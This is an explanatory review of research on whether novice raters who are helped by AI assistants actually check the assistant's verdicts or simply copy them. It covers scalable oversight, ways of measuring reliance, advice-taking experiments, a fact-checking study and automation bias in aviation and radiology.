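# Do AI-assisted novices evaluate AI outputs or defer to the assistant?

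## What separates evaluating an AI output from deferring to an assistant?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge what the models write. These raters read a model's output, such as an answer to a medical question or a summary of a contract, and record whether it is correct, whether it is safe, or whether it is better than another output. Developers use the ratings to train models, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that adjusts a model to produce more of what raters marked highly. They also use ratings to test models, both before release and while the models are in use. AI systems now do some of the rating, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human judgments are still used to train and check those AI raters.

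Many raters are novices, meaning they have no expertise in the subject of the output they judge. Developers need more ratings than experts can supply. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes domains where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) notes that researchers who lack domain experts use large crowds of paid annotators instead. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited their raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. The pool was screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

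The work is also getting harder because each generation of models writes longer and more complex outputs (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*). One response is to give the rater an AI assistant that helps with the judging. It may offer a verdict ("this statement is inaccurate"), reasons for the verdict, a list of flaws, or only search results. The assistant may be the same model that wrote the output or a different one.

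Scalable oversight is research on methods that let weaker evaluators supervise more capable models, usually with AI help. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described her team's version as a kind of sandwich, in which the assistant checks facts better than novice raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The team aims to bring the novices up to the experts' level with the assistant's help, and uses the experts' answers to check whether this has worked. The larger hope is that a method validated this way will still work for models that no expert can check.

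### Deference and evaluation

Suppose a chatbot states that a bridge opened in 1932, and the assistant marks the statement as inaccurate. One rater opens the source that the assistant cites, finds the date 1934, and enters "inaccurate". Another rater enters "inaccurate" without opening the source, so the developer receives the same rating from both.

A rater defers to an assistant by adopting its verdict without a check that could have led to rejecting it, as when the rater accepts the verdict and moves on. A rater who opens the source to check the verdict is evaluating it, because acceptance then depends on whether the verdict is right and not only on the assistant having given it. A single correct rating doesn't show whether the rater evaluated or deferred, because the difference is in what the rater would have done had the assistant been wrong.

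A person's attitude toward the assistant does not show whether they are evaluating its output or deferring to it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat reliance as a behavior, separate from trust. In their example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. A rater can likewise distrust the assistant and still copy its answer.

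Raters often mix evaluating and deferring. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Together, the person and the model can do better than either alone, but the person never weighs the model's argument or spots a weak point in it. The gain comes from facts the person already knew, and it shrinks as models get those facts right too.

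### One score, two raters

In a hypothetical test of 100 true-or-false items, an assistant gives the right verdict on 85. Ann copies every verdict and scores 85. Ben accepts 80 of the 85 right verdicts and rejects 5 of the 15 wrong ones. Because the items are true-or-false, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer, so Ben also scores 85. Without the assistant, each would score 70, as in the first row below. Assistant-right items are those the assistant judges correctly, and assistant-wrong items are the rest.

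| | Correct on 85 assistant-right items | Correct on 15 assistant-wrong items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben, unaided | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Ann, assisted | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Ben, assisted | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Both raters scored 15 points higher with the assistant, but the totals don't show how differently they used it. Ben overrode the assistant ten times, meaning he rejected its verdict. He rejected one in three of the wrong verdicts and one in seventeen of the right ones. Rejecting ten verdicts at random would, on average, throw out 8.5 right verdicts and 1.5 wrong ones, for a score of 78. Ben's acceptance therefore depends to some degree on whether the verdict is right, while Ann's does not.

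The algebra is short. Let *p* be the share of items on which the assistant is right, *a* the share of right verdicts that the rater accepts, and *r* the share of wrong verdicts that the rater rejects. On true-or-false items,

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Ann has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, while Ben has *a* = 0.94 and *r* = 0.33. Both pairs give a total of 85, as do many others, so a reader cannot tell from the total alone which pair produced it.

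The formula also explains why evaluation so rarely raises total accuracy. Overriding a verdict gains a point if the verdict was wrong and loses one if it was right, so a rater scores higher than by copying only when more than half of the overrides are correct. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, the rater has to reject wrong verdicts at more than 5.7 times the rate of right ones, and with one that is right 95% of the time, at more than 19 times the rate. If Ben kept his present rates of acceptance and rejection while the assistant improved to 95%, he would score about 91 on total accuracy, below Ann's 95, even though she would still catch none of the assistant's errors.

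### Measures that tell them apart

One remedy is to compare the assisted rater's accuracy with the deference benchmark, which is the accuracy a rater would reach by always copying the assistant (85 in the example). Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight methods should ask whether a method outperforms simple deference to the model. In their first experiment, participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to a language model, still below the 75% that the model scored alone. The benchmark shows whether the person improves on the assistant's accuracy, but it is a poor measure of whether they evaluate its outputs. Ben would fall below it with a 95% assistant while still catching errors, and a rater who answers some questions from memory and copies the rest may exceed it without examining any arguments.

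Measuring accuracy separately on items the assistant got right and items it got wrong distinguishes evaluation from deference better than overall accuracy, which can hide a drop on the second group. Shi and colleagues define these measures as conditional probabilities, with *q*₁ for human accuracy where the model is right and *q*₀ for human accuracy where it is wrong, and they note that help can raise overall accuracy while lowering *q*₀. In their data, with an assistant that broke tasks into parts and filled in most of the answers, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues stress that the comparison is observational, so the assistant may not have caused the whole drop.

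An overall score for "appropriate reliance" can rise without any improvement in people's judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which natural-language explanations raised participants' score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following all advice more often raises the overall score, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

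Simpler measures of reliance do not show whether a person evaluated an output or deferred to it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the system's answer. (For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice as a share of the initial distance between them.) *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that agreement does not distinguish people who followed the AI from people who had reached the same answer on their own. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but it still counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch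 to a right one.

Schemmer and colleagues built their measure to deal with both problems. The person answers, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. The measure excludes cases where the first answer matches the advice, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. It summarizes the remaining cases with two ratios.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
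- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Perfect discrimination gives a RAIR and an RSR of 1. Suppose Ann and Ben had written down their unaided answers before seeing the verdicts. Both measures exclude the 67 of 100 items on which those answers agree with the assistant's. Of the remaining items, there are 24 on which the assistant could correct them and 9 on which it could mislead them. Ann always switches to the assistant's answer, so her RAIR is 24/24 = 1 and her RSR is 0/9 = 0. If Ben changes his mind only where he and the assistant disagree, he accepts 19 of the 24 corrections and resists 5 of the 9 errors, which gives him a RAIR of 0.79 and an RSR of 0.56.

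RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a person who ignores the assistant altogether has an RSR of 100%. Schemmer and colleagues measured both ratios in about 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a classifier. Participants who saw only the classifier's advice had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they gave up a wrong answer for good advice 29.6% of the time and a correct answer for bad advice 28.1% of the time. These nearly equal rates suggest stubbornness more than discernment, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Among participants who also saw which words had driven the classifier's decision, the rates were 38.9% for good advice and 30.6% for bad, which is a modest sign that they could tell the two apart.

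Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the assistant was right on each item. A rater who correctly believes that the assistant is right nine times in ten, and who has no other information about an item, is reasonable to follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong. They also point to a contradiction in the literature. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, this suggests that people follow the AI too little, yet researchers who grade item by item often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

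Their alternative starts from an ideal decision-maker who can only choose, item by item, between the person's own answer and the AI's. It then splits the real person's shortfall into a reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong items. In the example, if the items contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, the ideal score is 94: the 61 items that both get right, the 24 that only the assistant gets right and the 9 that only the rater gets right. Ann and Ben each fall 9 points short. Ann always follows the assistant, which limits her score to 85, so all 9 of her missing points are reliance loss. Ben follows the assistant in 23 of the 33 disagreements, and an ideal decision-maker who followed it equally often could still score 93. Only 1 of his missing points therefore comes from how often he follows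 the assistant, and the other 8 come from following it on the wrong items. Telling Ann to be more sceptical might help her, but Ben would need better ways to check which answer is right.

### What a valid test needs

All of these measures depend on the study's design, which must first include a group of raters who work without the assistant. Items that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The unaided panels of Shi and colleagues were right on 62.5% of all items but on only about 36% of those the model got wrong. Ben's 5 out of 15 on the assistant-wrong items therefore has to be compared with his unaided score to show whether the assistant made him worse. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse on assistant-wrong items with the assistant than without it. By that definition Ben over-relies, since he would have got 9 right alone, even though he evaluates some of the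 time. If he would have got only 3 right alone, the same 5 would count as an improvement.

Studies should assign the assistant at random, and some raters should never have it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) explains that people change as they get used to a tool. It separates the effect of first seeing the tool from the effect of growing accustomed to it. Together, these effects add up to the difference between people who always have the tool and people who never do. The paper also defines a "skilling effect", the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. If a study switches help on and off for the same rater, this effect affects the answers given without help. Of the 274 randomised trials the paper reviewed, only 51 addressed such changes in behaviour.

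Schemmer's ratios require each rater to answer before seeing the advice, which provides a personal baseline. But committing to an answer first can itself make people less inclined to follow the AI, so a study built this way may find less deference than the same raters would show in a job where the AI's verdict is on the screen from the start.

The correct answers, or ground truth, have to come from people who did not see the assistant's suggestions. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community meetings. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels adopted many of them, and grading the model against the resulting labels significantly raised its measured performance. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that experts were influenced too. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw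 its suggestions. If a test of deference used such labels as its answer key, some of the assistant's errors would count as correct, and a rater who copied them would be credited with good judgment. Shi and colleagues used only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated answer keys.

A subtler error is to sort items by what the model answered beforehand instead of what the rater saw. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants had reached the right answer although the model's recorded guess was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer during the live conversation, so those participants may have copied it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by the final verdict also has a limit, because an assistant can reach a wrong verdict and still find sound evidence. A rater may therefore do well on an item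 the assistant got wrong by relying on part of what the assistant supplied.

Finally, a test needs enough items that the assistant gets wrong, since Ann and Ben differ most visibly on those. Good assistants make few errors. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each participant saw four questions, and the model's guess was wrong on one. Researchers can choose items so that errors are common, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they showed each participant 16 reviews on which their classifier, 86% accurate in general, was right half the time. That choice also changes the deference benchmark, because a participant who copied every verdict in their study would have scored 50%. Alternatively, researchers can replace some of the assistant's correct verdicts with wrong ones and count how many the raters catch. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which twelve experts scored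 teaching videos first without seeing an AI's scores and then with them, after some had been deliberately falsified. The experts' first scores served as a reference free of the AI's influence.

Even a planted error shows only whether the rater rejected it. Only behaviour can show whether a rater checked the verdicts that turned out to be right, so Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions.

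### When deferring makes sense

Ann is not necessarily a bad worker. She gained 15 points over her unaided score without effort, and a developer who pays for accuracy would pay her as much as Ben. Schemmer and colleagues grant that always following an AI gives the best results if it performs better than the person on average and its errors follow no pattern the person could detect. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would also always follow the AI in that case. Both conditions may hold for a novice judging an answer in organic chemistry.

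But the overseer, meaning whoever relies on the ratings to keep the model in check, learns nothing from Ann's 100 ratings that the assistant's 100 verdicts did not already show. A majority vote of five raters like Ann would give the assistant's verdict again, now with the apparent backing of five people. If the assistant is the model that wrote the outputs, or has the same blind spots, the raters will miss the errors it cannot detect, and those errors will end up in the training data if the developer trains on the ratings.

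To measure what the overseer loses, Shi and colleagues use the "opportunity", which is the share of all items on which the human is right and the model is wrong. Adding it to the model's accuracy gives the score of a system that picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, though no developer has such a system. The opportunity is zero for Ann and 5 points for Ben, so the sums are 85% and 90%. When the same raters work unaided, their accuracy is only 70%, but the opportunity is 9 points and the sum is 94%. The least accurate ratings therefore contain the most corrections of the assistant's mistakes, and a developer who selects raters or assistants by total accuracy alone will discard those corrections.

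## How much weight do people give to advice?

Psychologists studied how people use advice for decades before chatbots existed, and mostly found that people follow it too little. This doesn't rule out the worry that novices will copy whatever an assistant tells them, because people who follow advice too seldom overall can still follow it on the wrong items. How much advice a person should take also depends on how much that person knows.

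### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then decides whether to change their own. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a typical version with 30 undergraduates.

1. **First estimate.** The participant answers 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose she answers 1905.
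2. **Advice.** The computer repeats each question and shows her first answer next to another student's, for example 1830.
3. **Final estimate.** She enters a final answer, which can be either of the two years or any other.

Yaniv paid a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average, so participants had a reason to use the advice well. Each person's weight of advice then follows from the three numbers:

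weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

If the participant settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she copied it.

The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisers were students like themselves and about as accurate, so a weight near 0.5 would have made sense. From the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight was 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had already called this habit egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Their participants noticed whether advice was good or poor but discounted both. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion and can only guess at the adviser's.

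Later experiments have mostly produced similar results. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Yaniv's students got most of the benefit of advice just by considering a second opinion. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45, and he calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%.

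An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone in a group moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten copied it and six ignored it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, separated these cases in more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response and outright copying was fairly rare, but in some experiments people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

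For the question of evaluation, it matters more whether people give good advice more weight than bad. Yaniv tested this in a third study with 76 participants. A computer generated advice that was 15 to 75 years earlier or later than each person's own answer. Half of it pointed toward the true date and half away from it. Averaged over near and distant advice, the more knowledgeable participants' weights were 0.31 for advice that pointed toward the true date and 0.23 for advice that pointed away from it. The less knowledgeable participants' weights were 0.37 and 0.32. Both groups could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the less knowledgeable still moved almost a third of the way toward advice that led them away from the true date.

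### The ideal weight

How much weight should a person give to advice? Suppose that a novice and an assistant each estimate a number. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, meaning that a large error by one says nothing about the other's. Let σₙ² be the variance of the novice's error and σₐ² the variance of the assistant's. (The variance is the square of the typical spread.) If the novice gives the advice a weight *w*, the final estimate is (1 − *w*) × own + *w* × advice, and the variance of its error is

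(1 − *w*)²σₙ² + *w*²σₐ².

This is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where (1 − *w*)σₙ² = *w*σₐ². Solving for *w* gives

ideal *w* = σₙ² ÷ (σₙ² + σₐ²).

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same rule to model how a person combines a prior belief with an adviser's recommendation. When both sources are equally accurate, the rule gives the advice a weight of 0.5, which is more than Yaniv's students gave it.

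If the novice's errors have a spread of 20 and the assistant's have a spread of 10, the ideal weight on the assistant's answer is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. A novice who uses that weight ends up with an error spread of 8.9, compared with 10 for one who copies the assistant. Weighting the two answers equally gives 11.2, and the 0.27 weight of Yaniv's students would give 14.8. No fixed weight would do better than moving 80% of the way to the assistant's answer on every question, though an observer might mistake this for blind trust.

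An expert with an error spread of 5 should give the same assistant's advice a weight of only 0.2. Experts may therefore take less advice than novices even when both groups weigh it correctly.

The ideal weight rises further when the novice and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight in this example is exactly 1, because the novice's own estimate adds nothing useful. Errors could be this correlated when the novice learned the subject from the same web pages as the assistant.

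On a true-or-false item, a rater can't compromise between their own answer and the assistant's. In that case, the same reasoning supports Guo and colleagues' point that it is reasonable for a rater with no other information about an item to follow a more accurate assistant.

If people evaluate advice, they should give it more weight when it is good and less when it is bad, as they did slightly in Yaniv's third study. A high weight of advice alone doesn't show whether a person judged the advice, since they could apply a weight of 0.8 to every question without checking any of the answers.

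### Advice from algorithms

People are often said to distrust advice from machines, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. The usual source is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In its experiments, participants chose between relying on a statistical model's forecast and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes.

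Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have read too much into this result, because participants who had not seen the model's mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent. To find out how people treat an algorithm before they have seen it fail, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and were then told that either an algorithm or earlier participants had estimated 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about romantic attraction. Asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, 119 researchers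 expected, on average, that people would give the human advice more weight.

People's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. In a further experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Given a choice between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate.

Even people who preferred the algorithm gave it far too little weight. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that used the guesses of 314 people, and told others that it came from one of those people. If the guesses are independent and unbiased, their average has 1/314 of the variance of a single guess, and the formula above gives an ideal weight of 99.7%. Participants moved 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate and about a quarter of the way toward the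 single person's.

Experts took even less advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast three events: how many electric cars Tesla would deliver, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formially begin to leave the EU by mid-2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals largely disregarded both. On the forecasts, the public was more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people. This suggests that the professionals' own knowledge didn't justify ignoring the algorithm's advice.

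That result depended on the quality of the advice, which was mostly good. The exception was the sanctions question, where the advice gave a 12% chance to something that did happen, so people were right to ignore it. An expert who discounts all advice will lose accuracy with a good assistant but be harder to mislead when the assistant is wrong.

### Advice from language models

Several experiments have repeated the procedure with language models as advisers. An early one, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, with advice from a GPT model and a chance to change their answers. Students did not give the advice significantly more or less weight when they were told it came from a human expert instead of a chatbot, when it included a written justification, or when it was correct. If they had evaluated the advice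 successfully as a group, they would have given correct answers more weight.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students in Japan to estimate how much of a news article a human had written and how much an AI had generated. The students relied more on advice from GPT-4 and from linguists than on advice from other students, but whether they preferred the linguists to GPT-4 changed between two rounds of the experiment. Their estimates improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it. When the advice was far from their first estimate, students were more likely to adjust their answer, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice.

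Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast figures for a fictional city manager's job. When participants saw two recommendations, one labelled as an employer's AI system and the other as a personal AI assistant, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and about two thirds to the two AI sources together. That is well above the weight of 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave to advice, though those students saw only one adviser. When getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some participants skipped it.

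How expert people feel can also change how they react to an assistant that sometimes declines to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested this with financial advice from an AI. In the control group, people who considered themselves financial experts accepted 38.2% of the advice. Abstention made self-described experts more likely to accept the advice the AI did give, and made people who felt they had little expertise less likely to accept it. How expert participants felt may differ from how much they knew.

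People can also like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or a person. Final donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who received no advice. Decisions about donations have no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to factual judgments.

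### A fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) is the study closest to a rater's job. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each screen showed a statement, a link to a Google search and an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Participants entered their own probability on a slider, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

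The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, working without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues first calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right, compared with the 73.3% they would have got right by copying the AI.

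The near tie hides large differences between statements. Agarwal and colleagues measure these with a function, *V*(*x*), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI puts the probability of truth at *x*. A person who always copied the AI would be right with probability *x* when *x* is above one half and 1 − *x* when it is below, which is the deference benchmark calculated separately for each level of the AI's confidence.

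| AI's probability that the statement is true | Participants' accuracy, *V*(*x*) | Accuracy from copying the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

Participants did better than the AI when its estimate was uncertain and worse when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that people respond too little to confident predictions. Someone who correctly combined the AI's estimate with what they knew would do at least as well on average as by copying it, since copying is always an option. Laziness can't explain the shortfall, because copying the AI would have taken less effort and scored higher.

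### Overconfidence and effort

The shortfall could mean that people trust the AI too little or that they trust themselves too much, and *V*(*x*) alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. One clue is that 29% of the statements participants rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. In a second stage, Agarwal and colleagues had participants judge some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it. The answers without the AI showed how reliable people's own information was. The economists used this to work out how strongly a perfect reasoner would react to each source, and compared that with how strongly participants reacted.

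Participants reacted to the AI's estimate about as much as they should have, but far too strongly to their own information. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, which assumes that all participants combined the two sources in the same way.

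Professionals seem to make a different mistake. In a simple model where the correct weight on each source is 1 if the sources are independent, the fact-checkers gave 0.8 to the AI and 1.6 to themselves. (These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so they can't be compared with the weight of advice.) In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, radiologists gave 0.26 to the AI and 0.87 to themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside help, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to help. If so, teaching novices to be more sceptical of the assistant would address the wrong problem in a task like this one.

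Seeing the AI's estimate also made participants check less for themselves. The share of statements for which they said they had used an outside source fell from 69% to 63%, clicks on the search link fell from 42% to 37%, and the average time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds. Participants cut back most where the AI was confident. They took about 40% less time when it was certain that a statement was true than when it was completely unsure. The effect on the quality of their own information was small. It was clearest on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the share that participants would have judged correctly on their own information fell by 2.7 points.

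### Dividing the work

Agarwal and colleagues used *V*(*x*) to predict how well different ways of sharing the work would perform, then tested five of them in the second stage. The table also includes the score of the AI working alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a rough version of the estimate (three levels) | 72.5% |
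| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best policy, which developers of rating systems call confidence routing, let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. It also cut the average human time per statement by more than half, counting all statements. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made no measurable difference, since an estimate close to 50% gives them little information.

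Participants' overrides might still have contained useful information about the AI's confident mistakes. To check, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that combined the AI's estimates with the probabilities participants entered after seeing them. It was 75.3% accurate overall, about the same as the best policy, and no better than the AI alone on statements where the AI was confident. Participants caught some confident errors, but they also rejected so many correct verdicts that even the best possible analysis of their answers could hardly have shown which overrides to trust.

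Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what people would add to a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Their help would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o, because they would barely outperform Sol on most of those statements. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would drop to 83.0%, because they would override too many confident and correct verdicts.

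When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the answer key, they found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so some of Sol's apparent errors were not errors. The estimate also takes *V*(*x*) from the 2024 participants and assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o. People who knew Sol's record might override it less often, which would bring their accuracy closer to Sol's but mean they caught fewer of its mistakes.

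## When do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study lost accuracy because they rejected too many correct AI verdicts. Research on automated aids in aviation began with the opposite problem, in which operators rely on a device when it is wrong.

### Errors in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, as cockpits, power plants and intensive care units acquired computers that monitored systems and recommended actions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates in a simulated flight task with and without such a computer. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them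 with the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of error.

- **Omission error:** the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.
- **Commission error:** the person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

A rater makes an omission error when they approve an answer that contains a false date because the assistant did not object. They make a commission error when they mark a true statement as false because the assistant called it false. With a commission error, the rater knows which statement to check because the assistant has pointed it out.

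*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, examined both kinds of error in breast screening. Ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports results for 60 cases. When the tool missed a cancer, an omission error, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. When it raised a false alarm, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% of the cases instead of 21%. Readers also looked slightly less often at the scans with missed cancers, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. The study was a small pilot with 14 cases of each type of AI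 error, and every reader worked unaided first, so the order of the rounds may have affected the results.

Professional pilots make both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing confirming cues that had not been there, which is a reason to doubt raters who report that they checked an assistant's verdict. A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects both beginners and experts, and that simple practice does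 not cure it.

### What expertise changes

Experts should find a machine's errors easier to catch because they can check its answer against their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

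| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups differed mainly when the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists rejected 18% of the right suggestions and at least 45% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance depended on whether the suggestion was right. The inexperienced radiologists rejected 20% of the right suggestions and at least 20% of the wrong ones. They may have rejected more of the wrong ones, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. But these figures give little evidence that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

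Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The table therefore shows that the radiologists were more accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but not how much the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy compared with having no AI.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced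 ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Still, the inexperienced readers were the most easily swayed, even though the three groups judged these scans about equally well without the AI.

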